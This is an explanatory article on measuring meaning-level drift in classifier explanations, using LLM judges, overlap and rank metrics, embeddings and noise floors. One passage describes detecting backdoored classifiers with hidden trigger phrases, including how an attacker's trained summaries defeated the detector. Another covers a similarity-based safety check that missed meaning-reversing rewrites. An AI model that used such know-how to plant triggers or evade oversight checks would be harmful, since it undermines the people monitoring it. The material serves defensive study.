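# Using language models to judge whether a classifier's explanations have changed meaning

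## What it means for a classifier's explanation to change its meaning

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. News sites use classifiers to separate toxic comments from acceptable ones, and researchers train them to recognise diseases on X-rays. Many classifiers come with explanations, which are whatever the system offers as the reason for a label. Developers regularly retrain and replace classifiers, and they usually check that the labels are still right. Even when the labels are right, the explanations can change. One way to measure the change is to show the old and new explanations to a large language model, known as a judge, and ask whether they differ in meaning.

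Two versions of a comment-moderation classifier might both label the comment "Go back where you came from, idiots" as toxic. The first version's explanation highlights "idiots", while the second's highlights "go back where you came from". The label is the same, but the reason has changed from insult to hostility towards outsiders. Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, already separates the two. Its documentation, *How it Works*, lists "Insult" and "Identity attack" as separate scores alongside general toxicity. The two versions might also label other comments differently. The first might not flag "Go back where you came from", and the second might not flag "you idiots".

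### How explanations are made

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human-written explanations and sorts them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. For a classifier's output, the useful forms are highlighted words, importance scores and written justifications.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses highlights from both people and the classifier. Annotators mark the words that justify a label, and a word counts as highlighted if at least half of the annotators who marked anything chose it. The classifier's highlights are the words that receive most of its attention, which is the set of weights the network uses to combine information from different parts of the text.

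A highlight is often based on a list of importance scores, one for each word or word fragment. Methods that produce these scores are called feature attribution methods, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families. The simplest deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. If the first moderation version gives the full comment a 0.95 probability of being toxic, and 0.40 without "idiots", then "idiots" scores 0.55. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words. These methods can rank the same words differently. Single-word scores are also less suited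 to phrases like "go back where you came from", where no one word carries the hostility. For such cases, Sun describes methods that score pairs of words or whole phrases.

A written justification is one or more sentences of ordinary prose, such as "The comment insults its readers." Sun distinguishes between systems that predict a label and then explain it, systems that write the explanation first and infer the label from it, and systems that produce both together. In the first kind, the label exists before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the label.

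A judge that reads text needs importance scores converted into words, and the conversion itself affects the result. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a language model explanations of how three question-answering models had answered one question, and had it predict their answers to a second question about the same passage. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, a fixed template naming the most important sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. A template naming the most important token (a word or fragment) changed it by about one point at most, in either direction. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Predicting answers differs from comparing explanations, but fluent wording evidently does not replace missing context, and a judge that receives only the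 word "idiots" has little information to compare.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Most readers would accept "idiots" as a reason for calling the comment toxic, even if the word had little to do with the label. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator that learns from human explanations and then writes similar ones for the model's decisions. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a court relies on a prediction of reoffending because the explanation sounds right.

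To test whether highlights are faithful, researchers delete the highlighted words and check whether the classifier's confidence drops, or keep only those words and check whether the label stays the same. Sun points out that such edits can produce inputs unlike the ones the model normally handles, so a drop in confidence may partly reflect the damage to the text. Written justifications are even harder to test because they aren't part of the input and so can't be deleted from it. A common test is to insert a word that changes the prediction and check whether the new explanation mentions it.

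Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had the language model DeepSeek-R1 classify film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries and explain each label, then compared the explanations with the word weights of simple linear classifiers. Explanations of correct labels mentioned more of the words that supported the label, while explanations of wrong labels mentioned more of the words that counted against it. This is some evidence that the explanations follow real cues, although the cues came from the linear classifiers rather than from DeepSeek-R1 itself. On the news items, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% after the strongest supporting words were deleted and 85.4% after random deletions, which suggests that its labels did not depend much on the supporting words.

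Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who rate explanations can only measure plausibility, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. The same limit applies to a language model that sees only two explanations. It may recognise that the first cites insult and the second cites hostility towards outsiders, but it cannot tell from the wording whether either reason determined the label.

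Jacovi and Goldberg set out, but do not defend, this literature's awkward assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. In the moderation example, this would discredit the highlighting method without implying anything about the classifier. However, the argument applies only to models that agree on every input, so it does not cover two versions that agree on one comment, or perhaps on a few hundred test comments, but classify "you idiots" differently.

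### Three kinds of drift

Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in how inputs relate to correct labels. *Drift Happens* (2026) defines it narrowly as a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, so the same input may need different labels at different times. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, including "virtual drift", in which the mix of inputs changes but their correct labels may not. If a harmless nickname becomes a slur, comments that moderators used to approve become toxic. A classifier that hasn't been updated will misclassify those comments and give the same explanations as before.

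Explanation drift is any measured difference between explanations from two versions, times or conditions. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measures it as the change in importance scores between successive rounds of training. The scores come from a probe set, a fixed set of inputs explained each time, so a difference cannot come from a new sample of texts. In one experiment, he added a marker word that gave away the label to about 80% of the training examples. The share of importance on the marker peaked around the point where the explanations settled, while accuracy on clean examples stayed fairly high, though the best accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points lower than in the runs without markers.

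The explanations can also change when the model does not. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a model that adds two numbers, f(x) = x₁ + x₂. In the training data x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both, so someone monitoring only the predictions would not detect the swap. But each number's Shapley contribution is its value minus its training average, so the average contribution of x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and that of x₂ falls from 0 to −1.

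Conceptual drift is the part of explanation drift in which the idea offered as the reason changes, and not only the words. It has nothing to do with concept drift beyond the unlucky resemblance of the names. The moderation comment can illustrate the difference:

| Explanation from the first version | Explanation from the second version | Explanation drift | Conceptual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "idiots" highlighted | "go back where you came from" highlighted | Yes | Yes |
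| "The comment insults its readers." | "The writer calls people names." | Yes | No |
| "go back" highlighted | "where you came from" highlighted | Yes | Probably not |
| "idiots" scores 0.55 | "idiots" scores 0.48 | Yes, slight | No |

The third row is debatable. The two highlights share no words but are parts of the same hostile phrase, though "go back" on its own could appear in many other sentences.

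Papers also use the term "semantic drift", but they may measure different things under that name. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, apply it to chest X-ray classifiers. They trained three image networks to distinguish five conditions and compared attribution maps, which show the image regions that influenced the label, from before and after the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points. With the attribution method LayerCAM, the network InceptionV3 had the most stable maps. Its highlighted regions before and after shared 0.777 of their combined area, against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, the order reversed, with 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for DenseNet201. They conclude that a claim about stable explanations has to name the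 attribution method. They also measured how far the highlighted region moved, how well the patterns correlated and how concentrated they were. None of these measures compares meanings in words. A clinician might see the same reason in two maps that cover different parts of the same shadow on a lung.

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) uses "semantic drift" to mean the distance between numerical representations of a model's written rationales as the wording of a programming task changes. More than half of the rationales that drifted strongly came with code that still passed the original tests. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) uses the same term for a different problem, in which generated text strays from its subject as it gets longer.

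### Who would use the measurement

Teams that retrain classifiers have the clearest need to check whether explanations have changed meaning. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, describe image classifiers that learn a series of tasks and keep their accuracy while their attention moves from, say, a bird's beak to the foliage behind it. Such a classifier may fail when the background changes. The researchers also warn about existing remedies that train a model to keep its earlier attention maps. If the attention was already on the foliage when the team stored the maps, the remedy keeps it there, so a low drift figure doesn't prove that the classifier's reasons are good.

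Compression raises a similar worry. *DART* (2026) trains a model on another model's written rationales and looks for cases where accuracy improves while the rationales become less safe. Teams that monitor a deployed classifier also often lack correct labels for new data, so they cannot simply recompute its accuracy.

Users sometimes have to replace a classifier. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in several research fields. Researchers who move to another classifier can count how often its labels match the old ones, but this count does not show whether the two classifiers flag the same comments for the same reasons.

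Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that rules in the EU, some US states and China require providers to document what changed after a substantial modification. An explanation of the new version alone cannot do this, because it doesn't show whether the old version relied on the same features. They imagine a medical chatbot that recommends urgent help in 90% of emergencies before an update and in 20% after it. Comparing the two versions might show that "chest pain" had become less important and words such as "mild" and "wait" more important. They want more than this comparison, including tests that connect the difference to the update and to the chatbot's behaviour. A language model that judges whether two explanations differ in meaning would provide only the comparison.

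A language model is attractive for that step because it can recognise "The comment insults its readers" and "The writer calls people names" as paraphrases, even though they have almost no words in common. It also costs less than human readers. Sun notes that evaluation by people takes so much time and money that researchers often limit it to a small subset of explanations. A team with 500 comments in its probe set and ten updates a year has 5,000 pairs to compare each year, or 15,000 readings if three people look at each pair.

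### What a trustworthy verdict requires

A bathroom scale that shows 73 kilograms every morning for a person who weighs 70 is consistent but wrong. If it instead shows 66, 74 and 70 within a minute, the average is right, but a single reading is too unreliable for judging a diet. Even a scale with neither fault is the wrong instrument for measuring height.

A judge is valid if its score measures the change in meaning. A judge that reports a large change whenever the second explanation is longer is not valid, even if it is consistent. A judge is repeatable if it gives the same score when it is shown the same pair again. Replacing the judge with a newer model changes the measuring instrument, so *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats each version of a judge as a separate measuring function.

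Suppose a judge finds a changed reason in 8% of the comments on which two versions of a moderation classifier agree. The team has to decide whether to hold back the new version, so it needs to know whether such verdicts are valid and repeatable enough to rely on.

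## Collecting explanations and comparing them without a language model

The 8% in that example depends on both how the team collected the explanations and how the judge compared them. If the old explanations came from last spring's comments and the new ones from this autumn's, or if someone updated the highlighting software in between, the new classifier did not cause all of the difference.

### Making the explanations comparable

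The team first chooses a probe set and keeps it fixed. Dhayalkar took 500 examples from validation data, which the classifier does not train on, and reused them after every round of training and in every repeat run. A moderation team would need comments like those the classifier processes in use, with enough of the rarer kinds, such as identity attacks, to detect a change in their explanations. It also has to keep the probe comments out of the training data for later versions.

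Next it fixes the explanation method and every setting. In Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray study, switching the attribution method reversed which network looked more stable. The settings include what replaces a deleted word in methods that delete words, the number of random variations of the input in LIME, and the prompt and temperature for a written justification. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two language models twenty or thirty times each. The average word overlap between GPT-4o mini's answers was 0.89 at temperature 0 and 0.52 at temperature 0.7. A team that saved its old justifications at temperature 0 and generated the new ones at 0.7 would measure a large drift even if the classifier had not changed.

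An importance score is computed for a particular label, so the team also has to fix the label. Dhayalkar used the correct label. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) compared pairs of classifier versions and computed the scores for both using the label that the newer version predicted. If each version's scores were computed for its own prediction, then wherever the two versions disagreed, one list would hold the evidence for "toxic" and the other the evidence for "acceptable", and the lists would differ for that reason alone.

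The team records the label and its probability with every explanation, then separates pairs whose label changed from those whose label did not. Suppose the label changed on 50 of 500 probe comments, and the reason also changed on 45 of those 50. The reason changed on 36 of the other 450 comments, or 8%. Pooling the two groups gives 81 of 500, or 16.2%, but comparing labels would have found more than half of those 81 cases anyway. The results should include both groups, because comments on which two versions agree are probably easier than average.

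Storing the full list of scores is worthwhile, because a team that kept only the top three words cannot later compute measures that need the other scores. Classifiers differ in how they split words into fragments. If one version scores "idiots" whole and the other scores "idiot" and "s" separately, the team has to add the fragment scores together before comparing.

### Two versions or two periods

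Running two versions of a classifier on the same inputs rules out the inputs as a cause of any difference in the explanations. A second design runs one version on inputs from two periods, such as comments from spring and autumn. This rules out the classifier as a cause, so it answers a question about the data. Because the two periods contain different comments, there are no pairs of explanations to compare, and the comparison has to be between the two collections.

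Mougan and colleagues make that comparison by training a second model to predict, from an explanation alone, whether it came from the old data or the new. They measure its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random new explanation above a random old one. An AUC near 0.5 means the model cannot distinguish old explanations from new ones. In one test, they left the individual distributions of two inputs unchanged but introduced a correlation of 0.2 between them. Statistical tests on each input separately found no significant difference (p = 0.33 and p = 0.60), but the Shapley values clearly differed. They designed the example so that the correlation would matter, using a target that multiplies the two inputs and 50,000 samples from each period.

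Amazon sold a simpler version, described in AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*. The monitor ranks features by importance in the training data and again in live data, and raises an alert if agreement between the two rankings falls below 0.90. AWS closed the monitoring service to new customers in July 2026, according to a notice in *Inspect Reports for Feature Attribute Drift in Production Models*.

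Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, used both designs on a set of card transactions. He trained one fraud detector on the earliest 60% and ran it unchanged over four later periods, then trained four more detectors, one on each period. The share of total importance held by the fixed detector's five most important features barely changed, from 18% in the first period to 17% in the last, while its F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The five features may not have been the same in both periods. Explanations made for the fixed detector fitted the retrained detectors less well than fresh explanations did, so a team should rerun the explanation method on each new version.

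The classifier and the comments often change at the same time, because a team retrains on new comments and then compares today's explanations with last year's logs. If the team still has the old classifier, it can run both versions on both sets of comments to separate the two effects.

Changes in explanations are harder to interpret when a classifier has been replaced than when it has been retrained. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found, over 93,510 comparisons, that explanations of models with equivalent predictions can still emphasize different features, and that the gap is much larger between model families, such as decision trees and linear models, than within one family. Researchers who replace Perspective API with a different kind of classifier should probably expect considerable explanation drift even where the labels match.

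### Counting shared words

The simplest way to compare two highlights is to count the words they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of words in both lists by the number of words in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the old version's top three words are "idiots", "go" and "back", and the new version's are "go", "back" and "came", the lists share two of four distinct words, so the overlap is 0.5. With three words in each list, the overlap can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so the results for single comments are coarse.

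For the film review "the acting was dreadful and the plot was awful", one version of the classifier might highlight "dreadful" and the next "awful". The overlap is then 0, the lowest possible, though most readers would say that both versions labelled the review negative because of a harsh word. A small change in the classifier can cause this switch. If the two words scored 0.41 and 0.40 before the update and 0.40 and 0.41 after it, the top word changes and the overlap is 0 instead of 1.

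*Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) measured how much synonyms affect the overlap between explanations in a related setting. Burger's program searched for synonym replacements in the input that changed the explanation but not the classifier's output. In one description of symptoms, it replaced "worried" with "alarmed", and the explanation then listed "alarmed" instead of "worried". The Jaccard overlap between the two explanations was 0.40, but it rose to 0.64 with partial credit for synonyms. Among attacks on the symptom classifier that aimed to push overlap below 0.5, 98% succeeded by the plain Jaccard measure and 8% by the measure that gave partial credit. Much of the instability reported in earlier work therefore came from differences in wording.

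Burger's correction is hard to apply to a fixed probe set. He knew that "alarmed" corresponded to "worried" because his own program had swapped them. The film review involves no swaps, so someone has to decide that "dreadful" corresponds to "awful". The success rate also depends on the source of the synonyms. Averaged over four thresholds, the rate on the symptom data fell from 64% to 8% when similarity came from word embeddings, but only to 28% when it came from the WordNet thesaurus.

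Overlap can also be high when two explanations differ in meaning. The written justifications "The comment insults immigrants, not readers" and "The comment insults readers, not immigrants" contain exactly the same words, so their overlap is 1, but they contradict each other about who is being insulted.

### Comparing rankings

Rank correlation uses the order of all the words and so avoids the sharp cut-off after the top few. Spearman's formula, for n words without ties, is

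ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Suppose the old version ranks five words of the film review as "dreadful", "awful", "acting", "plot", "was". If the new version swaps the first two and also swaps "acting" with "plot", four words move by one place each, Σd² is 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The drift, as one minus the correlation, is 0.2, which seems a fairer description than an overlap of 0.

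But Spearman's formula gives every position the same weight. If "dreadful" and "awful" stay on top while the three weaker words reverse their order, Σd² is 8 and the drift is 0.4. Reordering words that hardly matter therefore counts twice as much as changing the top word. In a sixty-word comment, most of the words will be ones that hardly matter, like "was" and "the".

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, wanted a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, and chose rank-biased overlap for that reason. Amazon's monitor uses another, called nDCG. As *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021) sets it out, each feature contributes its old importance score divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is its position in the new ranking, and the total is then divided by the total for the old ranking. With old scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03 for the five words, the measures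 disagree about which change is larger:

| New order (old order: dreadful, awful, acting, plot, was) | Overlap of the top word | Spearman correlation | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful, dreadful, plot, acting, was | 0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| dreadful, awful, was, plot, acting | 1 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

Dhayalkar's *Reasoning Stabilization Point* uses Spearman correlation. He trained two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, as classifiers on two tasks. In SST-2, the classifier decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Each run lasted five epochs, or passes through the training data, and was repeated with three random seeds. After every epoch he computed gradient-based scores for the tokens of the 500 probe examples, took their absolute values and scaled them to add up to 1. Drift was one minus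 the Spearman correlation with the previous epoch's scores, averaged over the probe set.

The stabilization point is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, is no higher than the run's median drift. It came at epoch 3 in every run. In the ordinary runs, the best accuracy was on average at most one percentage point above the accuracy at epoch 3, and Dhayalkar concludes that explanations settle by the time accuracy levels off.

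The drift curves fall early, but the agreement on epoch 3 is less impressive than it looks, because any steadily falling curve gives epoch 3, whether drift collapses or barely declines. Five epochs yield four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. If each is lower than the one before, their median is the average of the values for epochs 3 and 4, which is the two-epoch average that the rule checks at epoch 3. The average it checks at epoch 2 is always higher. The drift values themselves are more informative than the epoch derived from them.

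Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign. If a word counts towards "positive" after one epoch and equally strongly against it after the next, its absolute score stays the same. The measured drift could therefore be zero even though the word's role has reversed.

*Delta-Audit* keeps the signs. Hemmat and Fatemi subtract one version's scores from the other's, feature by feature:

Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

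Here φ_A(x) and φ_B(x) are the importance scores that versions A and B give to the features of input x. The researchers compute each score by replacing one feature at a time with a typical training value, the same for both versions, and recording how far the classifier's score for the chosen label drops. If "idiots" fell from 0.55 to 0.10 and "came" rose from 0.05 to 0.45, the differences would be −0.45 and +0.40, showing that importance had moved from "idiots" to "came". The researchers also compute the Jaccard overlap of each version's ten most important features, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both versions distribute importance over the features in the same way and grows as the distributions diverge.

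They tested 45 pairs of versions, covering five types of classifier and three standard datasets (tumour measurements, wines and handwritten digits). Some pairs were controls. For example, changing how a nearest-neighbour classifier searches for neighbours should not change which ones it finds, and the overlap was 1.0. The largest divergence, 0.357, came from allowing deeper trees in a tumour classifier. The top-ten overlap is hard to interpret on the wine data because there are only 13 features, so any two lists of ten must share at least seven and the overlap cannot fall below 0.54.

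For a moderation team, it is more useful to check whether explanations and outputs change together. Hemmat and Fatemi correlate the total change in a case's scores with the change in the classifier's output for that case. For one change of settings on the tumour data, the correlation was 0.998. When they raised the number of neighbours from five to ten on the digits, the explanations changed more than in any other digit comparison, but the correlation was only 0.28. They suggest investigating an update if the correlation is below 0.2 and the explanations have changed substantially. They offer this threshold for tables with 13 to 64 features, so a team working with text would have to find its own.

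### Distance between sentences

Written justifications have no fixed list of features to rank. The usual approach is to turn each one into a sentence embedding, a list of several hundred numbers from a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine distance between embeddings u and v is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

In two dimensions, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) each have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the distance between them is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If v is (4, −3) instead, the dot product is 0 and the distance is 1.

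*Small Edits, Big Consequences* measured drift in its programming rationales this way. The researchers first replaced the function's descriptive name with the neutral word "solved", then swapped ordinary terms for obscure ones, such as "characters" for "phonemes", one at a time. Masking the function name alone raised the median distance from the original rationale from 0 to about 0.24. After ten steps, the upper quartile was about 0.35. More than half of the rationales that drifted strongly, meaning by 0.30 or more, still came with passing code. The paper calls such drift "narrative noise".

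That reading is plausible, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the starting value of 0 is the distance between a rationale and itself. The models ran at temperature 0.7, and the paper reports no distance between rationales from repeated runs of the same question, so an unknown part of the 0.24 may be ordinary variation between runs. Second, passing the original tests shows only that the code still solved the original problem. In some cases the new wording should have led to different code, and the rationale may have correctly reflected the new wording while the code did not.

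A more basic difficulty is that embeddings respond strongly to wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safety check that was supposed to stop rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check intervened when the cosine distance exceeded 0.4, and it stopped none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it. Two instructions that differed only in saying "Withhold the study drug" or "Administer the study drug" were 0.04 apart. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding the harmless words "very well" to a long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

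Frias traces the failure to the way people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes one word, while restating it faithfully replaces nearly all the words. In his texts, the reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatements about 0.06. When he compared reversals with paraphrases of equal overlap, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked them correctly 79% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so embeddings can distinguish reversals from paraphrases. But the best threshold moved by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on how much wording the two texts shared, and no single threshold worked well for both kinds of pair. The test set was small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and overlap, and one person labelled it.

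Explanations built from a template are especially likely to differ in meaning while sharing almost all their wording. "The most important word is 'idiots'" and "The most important word is 'came'" differ only in the last word, but they give different reasons. A language model that writes its justifications freely may instead reword the same reason each time. A distance of 0.1 could therefore reflect a new reason in templated explanations but a trivial rewording in freely written ones.

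### Choosing word overlap on purpose

Given these weaknesses, it may seem odd that a recent method for auditing classifiers uses word matching by choice. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, look for classifiers that an attacker has tampered with during training, so that a hidden trigger phrase produces the attacker's chosen label. They ask the classifier for a label and a one-sentence summary, and check whether the summary has any basis in the input. Their score is

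D = 1 − max(G_lex, G_tfidf)

G_lex is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input. G_tfidf is the summary's highest word-based similarity to any single clause of the input, with rare words given more weight. A high score means that the summary has little to do with the text. The score compares an explanation with its input, so it doesn't measure explanation drift, but a team could compute it for two versions of a classifier to see whether the newer version's explanations are less related to the comments.

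Liu and Zou considered using embeddings that recognise paraphrase, and call them a useful comparison to run. They left embeddings out of their method because an embedding model would be an additional verifier, separate from the classifier they were auditing. Their auditor can query the classifier but cannot see its internals, and has only a small set of clean examples. Counting words avoids the need to check a second model for errors.

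A fair summary can still get the worst possible score of 1. "The writer calls people names" does so for "Go back where you came from, idiots" because the two share no content words. Liu and Zou reduce this problem by using 256 clean examples to set a separate threshold for each predicted label, which accounts for how much the classifier normally paraphrases. On toxic comments, the score ranked tampered inputs above clean ones at least 98% of the time. In a test on news articles, they simulated an attacker who also trained the classifier to write summaries that looked well grounded, and the figure fell to between 37% and 57%, about the same as guessing.

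### What is left for a judge

Much of the work of comparing highlights needs no judge, because if two versions highlight the same words with nearly the same scores, the idea has not changed. The hard cases are those where similarity in wording does not match similarity in meaning, such as "dreadful" and "awful", or the two sentences about immigrants and readers. Nicholson measured only word overlap, but suggests using language models to evaluate whether two outputs are equivalent. Someone also has to decide how finely to distinguish reasons. "Dreadful" describes the acting and "awful" the plot, and a film studio might care about that difference even if a team monitoring a sentiment classifier would not. The formulas in this section cannot make that decision, but a team can write it into a judge's instructions.

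For written justifications, saving money by sending the judge only the pairs with low overlap would discard the one-word reversals that Frias's safety check missed.

Simple measures are still worth reporting beside the judge's verdicts. A Jaccard index computed from stored explanations stays the same even if the provider withdraws the judge model and the team switches to another. It also provides a baseline for the judge. If word overlap alone can predict nearly all of the judge's verdicts, the language model adds little. A person should first read the pairs on which the two disagree, those with high overlap and a verdict of "changed" or low overlap and a verdict of "same", because they contain both the judge's most useful findings and many of its likely mistakes.

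## How much explanations differ when the classifier has not really changed

Suppose the team retrains the old moderation classifier on the same comments with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices. If the judge compares the two copies and finds a changed reason in 7% of the comments, then the 8% it found between the old and new versions is little evidence that the update changed the classifier's reasons. If it finds 1%, the 8% deserves attention. The drift that appears when nothing of interest has changed is called the noise floor, and the pairs of explanations that a team collects to measure it are called null pairs. Formulas also need a noise floor. An average word overlap of 0.6 between two versions may be alarming or ordinary, depending on the overlap between two copies of the same version.

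Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe what can happen without a floor. They trained language models to reason in Greek, saw almost no change in accuracy, and built five more sets of training data to fix the problem, none of which helped. Then they trained one configuration three times with different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to interpret.

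Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures whether a model's behaviour has drifted and includes a standard check that two independent samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, do not. This works because Kaplan compares two rates. If ten answers change from safe to unsafe and ten others change from unsafe to safe, the rate of unsafe answers stays the same. Changed reasons can't cancel like this, because every pair of explanations that differs adds to the drift rate. The floor for explanations, meaning the drift rate when the classifier hasn't changed, will therefore normally be above zero.

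### New random seeds

A text classifier often consists of a language model already trained on a large amount of text, such as BERT, with a few new layers on top. The new layers start with random values. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in those starting values. They trained 16 pairs, one for each combination of four language models and four datasets. The two classifiers in a pair agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions.

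The researchers then took inputs on which both classifiers agreed and compared the quarter of the tokens that mattered most to each classifier. One film review described "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", and both classifiers labelled it positive. The first classifier's top tokens were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". The second's were "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and the two fragments of "deftly". The Jaccard overlap between the lists was 0.2. A judge could reasonably report that the reason for the label had changed from the film's substance to its skilful suspense. For another review, which praised "an infectious cultural fable", the two lists contained the same five words.

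One likely cause, which the researchers suggest, is that several words in a text may support the same label, so two classifiers can rely on different words and still agree. The difference in their reasons is real, but it counts as noise here because nobody chose it and any retraining could produce it.

Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with an untrained one, which had the same language model underneath but random values in the new layers. The average overlaps over the 16 cases were:

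| Method for scoring words | Two trained classifiers | A trained and an untrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients (gradients added up between a blank input and the real one) | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.65 | 0.29 |

With plain gradients, an overlap of 0.68 could come from routine retraining or from a classifier whose top layers have learned nothing, so a team using this method could not detect even a drastic change. KernelSHAP separates the two cases much more clearly, although its overlap for two trained classifiers is no higher. Before choosing an explanation method, it is worth measuring how much its explanations differ after routine retraining and comparing that with the difference after a change that everyone would consider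 large.

Two classifiers allow only one comparison per text. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) trained a hundred copies of the French language model CamemBERT to separate news from opinion articles, each with a different random seed. They also asked 42 French speakers to classify ten short excerpts and highlight the words that had decided their answer, using three colours to show how important each word was. To explain the classifiers' decisions, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network to the input words. This method always gives the same scores for the same network and text, so any variation between the copies' explanations of a text came from training.

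The researchers measured agreement by correlating each explanation with the average of all the others, then averaging the correlations. Over all words, the classifiers agreed with one another more than the readers did. The classifiers' average agreement was between 0.6 and 0.8 for news, and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion. When the researchers kept only the most important word in each explanation, agreement fell for both groups, but much further for the classifiers. Unlike the classifiers, the readers agreed slightly more on opinion pieces than on news. Bogaert and colleagues conclude that classifiers' explanations are not systematically more variable than people's. The readers may look more consistent than usual, because the researchers chose the ten excerpts from 16 that an earlier group of 26 readers had all put in the same class.

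A team that shows its judge only the top word should therefore expect a higher floor than one that shows the whole list of scores. Rounding the scores also changes the floor. When Bogaert and colleagues sorted them into four levels of importance, agreement on the top word rose and agreement over all words fell, though the classifiers were the same. The team has to measure the floor on explanations in the same form that the judge receives.

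All the copies agreed on the label for eight of the ten excerpts. For one opinion piece, 43 copies chose opinion and 57 chose news, though all 42 readers called it opinion. The two groups of copies had almost no top words in common. The top word was most often "raison", from a phrase meaning "to be right", in the copies that chose opinion, and a verb inside a quotation in those that chose news. Null pairs whose labels differ therefore need to be kept separate from those whose labels match, as with real pairs.

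The floor also depends on the task and the label. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 classifiers on each of several datasets and compared the explanations of those with equivalent accuracy. In the simplest task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the explanations hardly varied. They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Agreement for that class fell to about 0.7, because no word was the reason for the label. The amount of variation also differed significantly between two realistic tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news from opinion, which they attribute to the more distinctive vocabulary of the abstracts.

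Comment moderation has the same asymmetry. Toxic comments usually contain something an explanation can highlight, and acceptable comments are acceptable because they don't. If the judge finds more changed reasons among acceptable comments, that may only be because their explanations vary more even when the classifier has not changed, so the team should measure this variation separately for each label.

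### Running the explanation method again

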